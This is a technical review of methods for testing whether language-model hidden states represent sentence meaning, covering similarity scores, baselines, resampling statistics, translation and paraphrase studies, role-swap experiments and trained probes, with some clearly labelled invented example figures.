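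The win rate is the share of anchors whose paraphrase is closer than the control, with ties counting as half. A rate of 50% means the paraphrase and the control are closer equally often. The win rate depends only on which cosine is larger, so researchers can compare it across layers, models and measures.

In *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking*, Umair and de Ruiter (2026) used a trained embedding model to compare each of 78 short phrases with a paraphrase and an unrelated phrase. The average cosine was 0.861 for paraphrases and 0.654 for unrelated phrases, a gap of 0.207, and the paraphrase was closer in 77 cases (98.7%). Their example compares "was a really tough experience" with the paraphrase "was incredibly challenging and difficult" and the unrelated phrase "from the main hallway suddenly". Counting shared words would also pick the paraphrase here,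 because only the paraphrase repeats "was".

For the third score, the researcher computes each anchor's cosine with the paraphrases of all N anchors and finds the rank of the true one:

rᵢ = 1 + the number of other paraphrases pⱼ with cos(xᵢ, pⱼ) > cos(xᵢ, pᵢ)

Recall@k, a common summary, is the share of anchors whose true paraphrase is among the k closest candidates. Random guessing among N candidates gives an expected recall of k/N. Ranking the true paraphrase against all the candidates is a much stricter test than comparing it with one unrelated sentence. If the true paraphrase is closer than a randomly chosen other candidate 98% of the time, its average rank is 1 + 0.02 × (N − 1), or about 41 among 2,000 candidates.

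Acevedo and colleagues report recall@3 of 0.85 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.91 for Qwen2 7B and 0.55 for Gemma 3 12B, each at its best layer. Random guessing among the at least 1,600 or so candidates would give less than 0.002. Each figure comes from a single run with no estimate of uncertainty. The wrong candidates were paraphrases of other sentences, and none deliberately reversed the meaning of the right one, so topic and content words could often be enough to identify it. A researcher can make the test harder by adding each anchor's contrast sentence to the candidates.

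### An invented example

Suppose a researcher tests 100 anchors and gets the following centred cosines. These numbers are invented.

| Second sentence | Mean centred cosine | Gap | Paraphrase closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.62 | | |
| Unrelated | 0.08 | 0.54 | 98 of 100 |
| Contrast | 0.71 | −0.09 | 31 of 100 |

The comparison with unrelated sentences shows only that the vectors reflect something that anchors share with their paraphrases, which could be meaning, topic or wording.

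The contrast sentences help distinguish between these explanations because they share the anchor's topic and most of its words, but not its meaning. If sameness of meaning determined which vectors were closest, the paraphrase would be closer than the contrast sentence for nearly every anchor. It is closer for only 31 of the 100 anchors. If either sentence were equally likely to be closer, a count of 31 or fewer would occur only about once in 10,000 trials. The vectors usually change more when the wording changes than when the meaning does, which is the opposite of invariance. This result supports sensitivity to topic or wording, though a small, consistent difference between the vectors could still encode the meaning.

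Denning and colleagues' experiment with swapped nouns is a real example of this pattern. Expressed as a win rate, their result is that the passive paraphrase beats the swapped sentence 9 to 23% of the time for Llama 2, with lower ranges for the other three models.

Averages can also hide differences between anchors. A gap of −0.09 could arise if the paraphrase were closer by 0.20 for 31 anchors and further away by 0.22 for the other 69, or if it were closer by only 0.01 for the 31 and further away by 0.135 for the rest. A plot of the 100 differences would distinguish the two cases. In the first case, the researcher should check whether the 31 anchors have something in common, such as contrast sentences that use an antonym rather than a role swap.

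### Baselines without a trained language model

A baseline that uses no language model may reproduce some of a deep layer's success. The simplest is word overlap, measured as either the Jaccard index or the cosine between word counts. "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care" share three words, so the cosine of their word counts is 3/√(6 × 7), or 0.46.

A stronger baseline averages static word vectors, such as those from Word2Vec or GloVe. Related words have similar vectors, so this method can match "carefully" with "care" without processing the sentence as a whole. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) uses word counts and averaged vectors as baselines. It also includes SIF, which gives common words less weight and then removes the leading direction from the sentence vectors.

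Baselines that ignore word order can do well on ordinary similarity benchmarks because, as *An efficient framework for learning sentence representations* (2018) notes, such models are better at encoding which words a sentence contains. Wu and colleagues found that hidden states for "5+3" and "five plus three" were very similar, but averaged word vectors for the two should be similar too. They therefore also compared expressions with the same value but different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six". The hidden states for these were still more similar than those for expressions with different values.

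An untrained network with the model's architecture but random parameters shows how much similarity comes from shared tokens, pooling and the architecture. In thousands of dimensions, random vectors of equal length are nearly at right angles to one another. If each word is one token, the average input vectors of the two sentences about the rules would therefore have a cosine of about 0.46, the same as the cosine between their word-count vectors. Later layers mix the tokens and may bring the vectors of all sentences closer together, so the researcher should compare scores rather than raw cosines.

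*No Training Required* (2019) explored a related baseline for sentence classification, feeding pretrained word vectors into encoders with random parameters, including random recurrent networks. This baseline is harder to beat than a fully random network because the word vectors already place related words together. Published paraphrase scores for fully untrained Transformers appear to be rare, although Pythia's public checkpoints include the untrained model. Acevedo and colleagues used these checkpoints to track how much of a sentence's vector lay along the average vector of its translations. This share grew gradually during training, but they did not report paraphrase similarity for the untrained model.

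The model's own input layer is the closest baseline, because the deeper layers start from the same token vectors and add context. The researcher should average these vectors over all the tokens in the sentence, because last-token pooling would give every sentence that ends in a full stop the same vector, or nearly the same if the model adds position information.

Averaging only the last few tokens causes a milder version of this problem. Acevedo and colleagues averaged the last three and found low similarity between paraphrases in the early layers and high similarity in the middle layers. The sentences about the rules end with "observe the rules" and "followed with care", which share no words. In deeper layers, the hidden states of these last tokens can also reflect earlier words, including shared ones, and this may explain some of the rise in similarity. Comparing the averages of all the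 input vectors would show how much similarity comes from the words alone.

Suppose the researcher runs these baselines on the same 100 anchors. The numbers are again invented.

| Method | Closer than unrelated | Closer than contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 93 | 2 |
| Untrained network | 92 | 2 |
| Input layer | 96 | 4 |
| Averaged static vectors | 97 | 5 |
| Deep layer | 98 | 31 |

The deep layer's score of 98 is not evidence of anything the model computed, because averaged static vectors score 97. Its score of 31 against contrast sentences does suggest that the layers added something, even though it is far below 50.

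Denning and colleagues' sentences allow the same comparison. Any method that ignores word order treats the swapped sentence as identical to the original, so the passive's win rate is 0%. Llama 2's win rate is higher, at 9 to 23%, so something other than which words the sentences contain affected its vectors. That could be information about roles, word order, or unrelated variation between sentences.

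For a fair comparison, the researcher should give every method the same anchors and controls and correct every set of vectors in the same way. Win rates and ranks are easier to compare than gaps, because a 0.1 difference in word overlap is not equivalent to a 0.1 difference in cosine. The researcher should also put a confidence interval on the difference between the deep layer and the best baseline.

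### Resampling groups instead of pairs

A group of 20 paraphrases of one message contains 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so 100 groups contain 19,000 pairs but only 100 independent messages. If all 20 versions of a message repeat an unusual word, that word alone may make all 190 cosines high.

Let ρ be the correlation between cosines from the same group. If it is the same for every two pairs, then 19,000 pairs are worth only

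19,000 / (1 + 189ρ)

independent ones. For ρ = 0.3, this is about 330, and a confidence interval that treats all the pairs as independent would be 7.6 times too narrow. Reusing sentences across pairs has a similar effect. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic test, more than 1.2 million pairs with different values came from only 1,123 expressions in each notation.

The bootstrap can handle this dependence if it resamples whole groups. The researcher draws 100 groups at random with replacement, keeps all the sentences in each, and recomputes the score. After a thousand or more repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores give a 95% confidence interval. Dasgupta and colleagues used this method with 1,000 repetitions and 1,400 groups, but for intervention effects rather than cosines.

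If the bootstrap draws a group twice and recomputes the ranks, the list of candidates will contain duplicates. A simple way to avoid this is to compute every rank once, using the full list of candidates, and then resample the ranks by group.

The bootstrap is also unreliable for win rates near 100%, because it can only reuse the few failures in the sample. For their 77 wins out of 78, Umair and de Ruiter give a bootstrap interval of 96.2 to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, would be 93.1 to 99.8%. In the invented example, the Wilson intervals are 93.0 to 99.4% for the 98 wins and 22.8 to 40.6% for the 31 wins.

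### Testing many layers and fixing thresholds

A permutation test checks whether a gap could be due to chance. For each anchor, the researcher randomly swaps the labels "paraphrase" and "control" or leaves them alone, then recomputes the gap, and repeats this shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as far from zero as the real one. *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025), which compares how models process active and passive sentences, used 10,000 shuffles within paraphrase pairs. If a message has several paraphrases, the researcher should swap the labels for the whole group at once.

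Testing every layer requires a stricter significance level. The Bonferroni correction, which Denning and colleagues used, divides the level by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes 0.0016 for 32 layers. A test with 500 shuffles could never reach that level, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002, when the real arrangement counts as one of the outcomes.

*Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. This procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its position times q/m. That result and all those before it count as significant. With q = 0.05, at most 5% of the significant results should be false positives on average, although the guarantee depends on how the tests are related.

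Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, which makes the Bonferroni correction overly cautious. A permutation test can allow for this by swapping the same labels in every layer and recording only the largest gap from each shuffle. A layer's real gap is then significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. If gaps vary much more in some layers than in others, the researcher should first divide each layer's gap by its standard error.

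Some studies need a cosine threshold above which two sentences count as having the same meaning. The researcher should choose it using one set of messages and report its accuracy on another, with all versions of a message in the same set. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.35, halfway between the averages for paraphrases and unrelated sentences, might separate those two kinds well, but it would probably also accept most contrast sentences, whose average is 0.71. The researcher should also decide in advance which controls and baselines the model must beat, and by how much.

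### What a report must state

1. The number of independent messages and of sentences per message, how the researcher obtained the paraphrases, and who checked their meaning.
2. The average word overlap and length in tokens for each kind of pair.
3. The exact model, the input template, the layer, and the tokens that went into each sentence vector.
4. The similarity measure, any correction, and the reference sentences used for it.
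5. The mean and distribution of the cosines for paraphrase, contrast and unrelated pairs, before and after correction.
6. The gap and win rate against each control, and the paraphrase's rank with the number and kinds of candidates.
7. The same scores for word overlap, averaged static vectors, an untrained network and the model's input layer.
8. Confidence intervals from resampling whole groups, including one for the difference between the chosen layer and the best baseline.
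9. The number of layers, pooling methods and measures tried, the results for all layers, and the correction for multiple tests.
10. The data used to choose the layer and any threshold, and confirmation that the final test used different messages.

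## What the test has found inside language models

Most published tests find that the similarity between hidden states of sentences with the same meaning is usually low in a model's first layers, highest in the middle and lower again at the end, for both English paraphrases and translations. It is harder to establish how much of the similarity comes from meaning.

### English paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3

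The fullest results for English paraphrases come from Acevedo and colleagues. They had Gemini, a commercial language model, write sentences such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn". Each sentence had six to ten words, followed a fixed grammatical template and contained no proper names. After discarding templates with fewer than five sentences, they had 2,098 sentences from 96 templates.

The researchers then paired each sentence with three kinds of partner. The first was a paraphrase with different grammar, which ChatGPT wrote. The researchers discarded any pair with a word overlap of 0.65 or more, which left roughly 2,000 pairs. The second was a "syntax twin", a sentence with the same template and an unrelated meaning. The twins' average word overlap with the originals was 0.1. The third was a set of translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, also by language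 models. For each language, a native or advanced speaker checked at least 50 translations, and the researchers revised the procedure until every translation in the sample was acceptable.

Acevedo and colleagues compared the originals with their partners at every layer of DeepSeek-V3, using neighbour-rank similarity, which is high when sentences that are close neighbours stay close neighbours after rewording. For paraphrases, the score was low in the early layers, rose with depth, stayed high throughout the middle and fell clearly only at the last layer. The scores for the syntax twins were high from the first layer onwards and varied much less. When the researchers shuffled the pairs so that each original had the wrong partner, the score was about 0 at every layer, so the high scores can't come from a general tendency of the model's vectors to point the same way.

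Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the early layers mostly register words and grammar, which differ between paraphrases, and that the middle layers combine these into a meaning, which is nearly the same across them. The late layers prepare the next word, so it would not have been surprising if similarity had declined earlier. Because it didn't, the results suggest that the model carries the information from the middle layers almost to the end. Some of the early rise in similarity may also come from pooling only the last three tokens.

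*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related change with depth in comparisons between different models. Scrambled inputs, which keep a sentence's words but not their order, aligned better than paraphrases at first, but paraphrases aligned better by the end of the early layers.

### Removing what a sentence shares with its translations

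To find out what the similarity consists of, Acevedo and colleagues removed part of each vector and measured the score again. For each English sentence, they averaged the vectors of its six translations to get a "semantic centroid", T. The translations differ in words and often in grammar, so the average should mainly keep what they have in common. The researchers then took the vector X of the English sentence and removed the part that lies along T:

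X′ = X − (X · T / ‖T‖²) T

They also removed the part of the paraphrase's vector that lies along T. Suppose the original's vector is (3, 1, 0), the paraphrase's is (3, 0, 1) and T is (2, 0, 0). The cosine between the two sentences' vectors is 0.9. Removing the part along T leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0, so all the similarity between the original vectors came from the part along T.

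Subtracting T itself would be a mistake, because it adds −T to both sentence vectors and can make them more similar. Suppose two sentences have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and T is (0, 0, 2). Neither vector has a component along T, so the formula leaves both unchanged and their cosine stays at 0. Subtracting T gives (1, 0, −2) and (0, 1, −2), whose cosine is 0.8. Acevedo and colleagues saw similarity rise in this way when they tried to remove it by subtracting the vector of the Spanish translation from both members of each paraphrase pair.

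Removing the part along T strongly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mostly in the middle layers. Centroids from four languages worked about as well as centroids from six. As a control, the researchers removed the part along the semantic centroid of an unrelated sentence instead. This also reduced the similarity, perhaps because all the centroids share a component, but by less. Most of the effect in the middle layers therefore depends on using the sentence's own centroid.

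This is stronger evidence than the layer profile alone. No English sentence went into T, and the original sentences were meant to contain no names that a translator would copy. Whatever the paraphrases share along T is also present in the model's hidden states for Arabic and Chinese, so it can't simply be shared English words. It could still be a shared topic. The centroid for "We must carefully observe the rules" comes from six sentences about rules, and the hidden state of a sentence about breaking the rules might lie along it too.

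### Grammar and meaning

Acevedo and colleagues also built a second kind of centroid, the "syntax centroid" S, by averaging the hidden states of sentences that share a template but differ in meaning. Removing the component along S eliminated much of the similarity between syntax twins. In most comparisons, it eliminated more than removing the component along another template's centroid did. The exception was in the middle layers for concatenated tokens, where the mismatched centroids had an unexpectedly strong effect that the researchers don't explain.

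They then removed each kind of information and measured the effect on the other. Removing the semantic centroid left the similarity between syntax twins largely intact, and removing the correct centroid had no more effect than removing a random one. Removing the syntax centroid from the originals clearly lowered their similarity to their paraphrases, especially in the middle layers, though less than removing the semantic centroid did. Removing a random syntax centroid had a smaller effect than removing the correct one.

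Acevedo and colleagues conclude that grammar is easier to isolate than meaning. They reason that two sentences with the same structure still share it after their meanings are removed, whereas removing the structure may also remove information that affects meaning, such as a noun's position relative to the verb.

Their recall results complicate this explanation. The table gives recall@3 at the best layer for each condition. Recall@3 is the share of originals whose own paraphrase is among the three closest.

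| Model | Nothing removed | Semantic centroid removed | Random semantic centroid removed | Syntax centroid removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Removing the syntax centroid made the right paraphrase easier to find in all three models. If removing it had damaged the representation of meaning, recall should have fallen.

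The two scores may disagree because of how the sentences were grouped. The 2,098 sentences come from 96 templates, about 22 per template, so many sentences probably have neighbours with the same grammar. If ChatGPT tended to reword such sentences in the same way, for example by turning actives into passives, their paraphrases would have similar grammar too. Neighbour-rank similarity would then partly reflect grammar, so removing grammar would lower this score while making each sentence's own paraphrase stand out more. Acevedo and colleagues did not test this possibility, but it makes the asymmetry weak evidence about how the model relates grammar to meaning.

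The table also shows that after the semantic centroid was removed, DeepSeek-V3's vectors still placed the right paraphrase in the top three for 66% of sentences, when guessing would almost never succeed. In the middle layers, the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length. Some of the rest must encode the particular wording, since later layers preserve it, and some may encode parts of the meaning that averaging over translations misses.

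The main results also held in Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, including the peak in paraphrase similarity and its reduction by the matching semantic centroid. The peak came much earlier in Gemma, so "the middle layers" is only a rough guide to where the effect will appear in a new model.

### What translations add

Translations are a stricter test than English paraphrases in one respect, because a sentence and its translation share almost no words. In DeepSeek-V3, the translations in all six languages had nearly the same layer profile as the English paraphrases, with slightly higher scores. Sharing words therefore did not give the paraphrases an advantage. The translations may have scored higher because they were faithful, while the paraphrases were deliberately loose.

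In 2024, Wu and colleagues compared English sentences with Chinese ones by taking the cosine between the last token's hidden states. Translations were more similar than non-matching pairs, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. They tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan 2 and BLOOM with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which newer models have since replaced. English dominated the training data of both Llama models, and Chinese dominated that of Baichuan 2, but the pattern also appeared in BLOOM, which had no dominant language.

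In their 2025 study of translated novels, Acevedo and colleagues extended the result to DeepSeek-V3 and to longer sentences. They paired English with Spanish, Italian, German, French, Dutch and Hungarian, with 1,000 to 3,000 sentence pairs per language. Their measure, information imbalance, is the one-directional quantity behind neighbour-rank similarity. It is near 0 when the nearest neighbours in one language predict those in the other, and near 1 when they don't. It was lowest in the central layers for every language pair, and shuffling the sentence pairs raised it to 1 at every layer. Neighbours in English also tended to predict neighbours in the other language better than the reverse, a difference that a symmetric measure such as cosine cannot detect.

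Work from 2026 has tested newer models, but not always with a baseline of unrelated pairs. Tamo and colleagues found the same rise and plateau in Qwen3 32B. They also tested BLOOM 7.1B on exam questions. The average cosine between English and the other languages was between 0.97 and 0.99 in the middle layers, then fell in the late layers to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi. Their main results include no unrelated pairs, so the height of the plateau is hard to interpret.

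*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) compared questions across languages in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, using translations by GPT-4. According to the appendix, the researchers moved the answer options ahead of each question to make the cosine similarity more pronounced. The size of that similarity is therefore a poor measure of how the models treat ordinary questions.

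### A plateau without shared meaning

Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, show how much difference a baseline makes. They trained four 24-layer, 1.4-billion-parameter models on English and Finnish text, varying the share of translated sentence pairs in the training data from none to 5%. For 2,000 pairs of translated news sentences, they averaged the hidden states over each sentence and computed the cosine between the two averages. As a baseline, they compared every Finnish sentence with 50 random English ones.

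The average cosine between translations followed the familiar pattern, rising quickly between layers 4 and 6, staying high through the middle layers and dropping sharply after layer 22. Random pairs of sentences followed the same pattern with lower cosines. Most of the pattern that other researchers have interpreted as a shared space of meaning therefore also appeared between sentences with different meanings. Leino and Tiedemann attribute it to anisotropy, in which the model moves all its vectors into a small region.

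Translations had higher cosines than random pairs in the trained models, but also in an untrained model with the same architecture. The untrained model has learned nothing about Finnish or English, so its gap must come from the input. Leino and Tiedemann suspect shared tokens, such as the names of people and places, which are common in news stories and which translators often leave unchanged. They conclude that cosine alone cannot show whether the trained models share representations between the two languages.

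A second measure, canonical correlation analysis, gave clearer evidence. It finds directions in the Finnish vectors and directions in the English vectors along which translated sentences vary together. Leino and Tiedemann used a version that gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the data. On 20,000 sentence pairs, the correlation rose to about 0.7 in the middle layers, far above its value for the untrained model or for shuffled pairs. The amount of translated text in training made no consistent difference, so even models trained without translated pairs had learned the correspondence.

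In the last layers, after layer 22, the cosine also fell sharply, while the correlation fell only slightly. If the model adds the same vector to the hidden states of all Finnish sentences, this can lower every cosine between Finnish and English without changing the correlation. The fall in cosine may therefore largely reflect the two languages moving apart as the model prepares to write in one of them, with the relations among sentences mostly preserved. This could also explain BLOOM's low late-layer cosines for Arabic and Hindi. Subtracting each language's average hidden state before taking the cosine would test this explanation.

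### What translations leave open

Translations can still share names. The sentences that Acevedo and colleagues used were designed to avoid this problem, but news stories have it, and novels probably do too, since translators usually keep the characters' names.

Comparisons with random sentences do not control for topic. Length can also affect the results, since long sentences tend to have long translations and averaging over more tokens raises the cosine. This effect can be smaller for Acevedo and colleagues' sentences, which have six to ten words, than for news stories.

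Questions raise one more problem, because a question and its translation have the same answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the end of the reasoning and the corresponding state for the same problem in English. Similarity to English was higher for widely used languages than for less widely used ones such as Swahili. But every answer was a number, identical in all languages, and the researchers point out that the similarity could come from the model preparing the same number. To distinguish shared meaning from a shared answer, a test would need pairs of different questions with the same answer.

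### Why the middle layers?

In October 2026, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues proposed a theory of the layer profile in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*. They built artificial languages in which each sentence starts as a single abstract symbol. Each round of rules replaces every symbol with two others, so four rounds produce a sentence of 16 tokens. Two languages share the rules and symbols of the early rounds but use different ones in the later rounds. The two sentences in a translation pair come from the same early expansion, which plays the role of meaning, and each is completed with its own language's later rules.

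For such languages, the researchers could work out the best way to predict the next token. The calculation goes up the tree from the tokens seen so far to more and more abstract symbols, then back down to the next token. With four rounds of rules, this takes seven steps. If a network performs one step per layer, its early and late layers handle symbols specific to one language, and its middle layers contain the symbols that both languages share. The similarity between translations is therefore highest in the middle layers. It is not perfect there, because the network must keep the language-specific details it needs for its prediction.

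Eight-layer Transformers trained on these languages had a similar profile, and so did OLMo 3 7B, an ordinary language model, on English and Polish sentences. Hidden states were also more similar across the two languages when the languages shared more of their rules. The theory shows that next-word prediction would produce a middle peak if languages shared their abstract levels. It assumes that they do, so it can't establish that English and Polish share theirs.

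Doshi and colleagues also distinguish similarity from alignment. Two languages have similarity when their sentences have the same neighbours, and alignment when they also use the same coordinates. Their theoretical network has similarity without alignment because each language uses its own coordinates, so a sentence and its translation would have a cosine of 0 even where their neighbours match well. In the trained Transformers, alignment appeared when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Two languages can therefore have a high neighbour-rank score and a low cosine, so a low cosine does not rule out shared structure.

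### Why a swapped sentence can still be closer

These results seem to conflict with those of Denning and colleagues, who found that "The author saved the lawyer" was closer to "The lawyer saved the author" than to its own passive paraphrase. The choice of layer does not explain the difference, since they found the same order throughout their models, but the two experiments used different tasks.

Neighbour-rank similarity depends on whether a sentence keeps its position relative to about 2,000 others, most of them about something else. Suppose the nearest neighbour of "The lawyer saved the author" is "The doctor rescued the patient". The score will be high if "The author was saved by the lawyer" is also close to "The patient was rescued by the doctor". This comparison doesn't depend on who saved whom, so vectors without any information about roles could score just as well.

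A small calculation shows how both results can come from the same vectors. Suppose each sentence's vector is the sum of three parts at right angles to one another. The first, of length 1, represents the people and the action. The second, of length 0.3, represents the wording, and the third, of length 0.1, represents who did what to whom. Rewording replaces the second part with another at right angles to it, and swapping the roles reverses the sign of the third. These are the cosines with "The lawyer saved the author":

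| Second sentence | People and action | Wording | Roles | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | New | Same | 0.92 |
| The author saved the lawyer | Same | Same | Reversed | 0.98 |
| The lawyer was saved by the author | Same | New | Reversed | 0.90 |
| We can barely see the stars | Different | New | Unrelated | 0 |

The paraphrase is much closer to the original sentence than unrelated sentences are, which is the kind of result that Acevedo and colleagues report. It is less close than a sentence that swaps the roles but keeps the original wording, as Denning and colleagues found. But its cosine similarity to the original is about 0.02 higher than that of a sentence that swaps the roles and uses the new wording, so the vectors do contain information about the roles.

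More generally, if the wording part has length w and the role part has length r, the paraphrase's lead over the swapped sentence in the original wording is

(2r² − w²) / (1 + w² + r²).

The swapped sentence is closer than the paraphrase whenever w² is greater than 2r². The length of the part that represents people and action does not affect which sentence is closer, but that part produces nearly all of the similarity in a comparison with unrelated sentences.

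Comparisons with balanced wording give mixed evidence on whether real vectors resemble this example. In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues wrote 50 sets of 24 sentences such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "The woman was given the milk by the man". Each set used the same three nouns and verb in 12 constructions, once with each assignment of roles. Pairs with the same roles had higher cosines than pairs with opposite roles in only a minority of comparisons. The more the constructions differed, the lower the cosine was, whether or not the roles matched.

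Wu and colleagues found a clearer effect of roles when they paired English sentences with formal descriptions of their meaning. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the description labels Eleanor as the agent and Evelyn as the recipient. In 2,233 cases, they also swapped the two names in the description, which changes the roles but keeps the same words. The correct description was closer to the sentence on average than the swapped one, even after they shuffled the description's parts. BLOOM, however, did little better than chance. The formal descriptions state the roles explicitly, with words such as "agent", so they may bring out information that has less influence on the vector of an ordinary sentence.

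Both studies included Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, so the difference in their results can't be entirely due to the models. Most likely, roles have a small influence on the cosine, which differences in construction easily outweigh.

Adding role-swapped sentences to the DeepSeek-V3 experiment would be a direct check, but neighbour-rank similarity would be the wrong score for it. The nearest neighbour of "The lawyer saved the author" would probably be "The author saved the lawyer", and their passives would probably be nearest neighbours too, so the score would be high even if each active sentence were closer to the wrong passive. Recall@1, the share of sentences whose own paraphrase is the closest of all, would count those mismatches as errors.

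### Which models researchers have tested

The models in these studies range from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. Between these in size are versions of GPT-2, Pythia, BLOOM, Baichuan 2, Persimmon, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. The role-swap results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the paraphrase results for DeepSeek-V3 come from sentences without role swaps. Larger models may give roles more weight, but none of these experiments tests that.

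All of these models have public parameters, since outside researchers cannot run the test on closed models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Acevedo and colleagues could use ChatGPT and Gemini to write their sentences but could not examine those models' hidden states. Even with public parameters, the test can require a lot of hardware, and they needed 16 high-end graphics processors to run DeepSeek-V3. The developers of closed models could run the same comparisons internally, but until they publish the results, any claim that those models share the middle-layer peak is an extrapolation from open ones.

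## How untrained similarity compares with trained probes

Cosine similarity depends most on the directions in which hidden states have large components, while a trained probe can use a single direction in which the components are small. A probe can therefore assign opposite labels to two hidden states that are almost identical by cosine.

### One small direction

The simplest probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates,

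score(h) = w · h + b,

and gives one answer if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Training sets the weights w and the constant b.

Suppose "The rules must be followed with care" has the hidden state u = (20, 1) and "The rules must be broken with care" has v = (20, −1). The first coordinate stands for everything the sentences have in common, and the second for whether they call for compliance. Their cosine is

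cos(u, v) = (20² − 1²) / (20² + 1²) = 399/401 ≈ 0.995.

A probe with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 gives them scores of 1 and −1, so it separates them perfectly.

Two sentences can also have a low cosine and still get the same answer from a probe. Suppose the large component lies on one axis for sentences about rules and on another for sentences about recipes, so that "The rules must be followed with care" is (20, 0, 1) and "Stick to the recipe" is (0, 20, 1). Their cosine is 1/401, or about 0.002. A probe with w = (0, 0, 1) uses only the third component, which represents whether a sentence calls for compliance, so it gives both sentences a score of 1.

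Centring does not reliably solve this. If each topic has its own large component, as in the second example, the average over many topics is close to zero, so subtracting it still leaves two sentences about rules with a very high cosine.

For a probe, the size of a difference matters only relative to the noise along the same direction. If the second coordinate varies around 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probe is right 97.7% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, it is right 69% of the time. The 20 does not affect either result. In practice, many probes are trained with a penalty on large weights. Using a small difference requires a large weight, so a probe can miss a very small difference unless the researcher standardises the coordinates first.

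Cosine similarity also determines how often untrained probes agree on two hidden states. If the weights w are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution instead of trained, the correlation between the scores w · u and w · v over many draws is exactly cos(u, v), and the chance that the scores have opposite signs is the angle between u and v divided by 180°. For the two sentences about rules, the angle is 5.7°, so about 97 of 100 random probes would give them the same answer, and training finds a probe like the other three, which give them different answers.

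Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove that whole-set measures such as CKA equal the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two sets of vectors across a range of decoding tasks. The readouts can therefore agree closely on average but disagree on a particular task. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) adds that the accuracy of a linear regression, unlike linear CKA, does not depend on how much variance a direction carries.

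### Small directions that a network relies on

Trained networks contain directions that matter but account for little of the variance in a layer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of binary inputs. One answer was a simple linear function of the inputs, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network answered both questions perfectly on new inputs, and its last step was to apply a linear classifier to the same layer for both. Yet the linear answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the nonlinear answer for only about 5%.

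This imbalance made the results of representational similarity analysis misleading. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Networks trained on the same hard question did not look particularly similar to one another. Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. Networks can also represent a nonlinear feature in several forms that are not linear transformations of one another.

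Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in Transformers, although the controlled tasks are much simpler than language. For a language model, the words in a sentence are plausibly an easy feature, and who did what to whom is a harder one. If so, these roles could have little effect on the cosine even in a model that tracks them reliably.

### Looking for roles with a probe

For antonyms, Diera and Scherp's probe found, with 98% accuracy, information that cosine similarity obscured. Agent and patient roles were a harder case. Denning and colleagues had found that swapping agent and patient moved a sentence's vector less than making the sentence passive did, but a small part of the vector could still have encoded the roles. In their second experiment, they looked for such a part.

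A probe trained only on active and passive sentences could succeed with a shortcut, labeling two sentences as equivalent whenever their nouns appear in opposite orders and only one contains "by". Denning and colleagues instead used all 1,200 of their sentences about giving because no single shortcut works across their 12 structures, which also include cleft forms such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man".

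They paired sentences that used the same nouns and verb, subtracted one sentence's hidden state from the other's, and trained a linear classifier to tell from the difference whether the nouns' roles were the same or reversed. They did this for each of the 66 ways to hold out two of the twelve sentence structures, training on 9,000 pairs from the other ten and testing on 200 pairs from the two held out.

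Many layers of the four models gave accuracies significantly above the 50% expected from guessing, but most were below 60%. The best was layer 5 of GPT-2, with a 95% confidence interval of 59.4 to 66.7%. In that layer, accuracy still ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures were set aside, and nearly 35% of the tests were at or below chance. Yu and Ettinger's classifier had also done little better than chance on phrases with balanced word overlap. Cosine's insensitivity to small directions is therefore probably not the only reason that roles affect it weakly.

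Attention gave a different result. Each layer of a Transformer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights for how much one token draws on another. For every sentence, Denning and colleagues took a head's ten weights between the two participants, the verb, and the object, and trained the same kind of classifier on them. This analysis covers only BERT, because some of the weights run from an earlier word to a later one, which the other three models don't allow. The classifiers did well with several of BERT's 144 heads, and best with head 5 in layer 11.

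| Grammatical features that differ | GPT-2 hidden states, layer 5 | BERT attention, layer 11, head 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8% | 80.1% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 78.4% |

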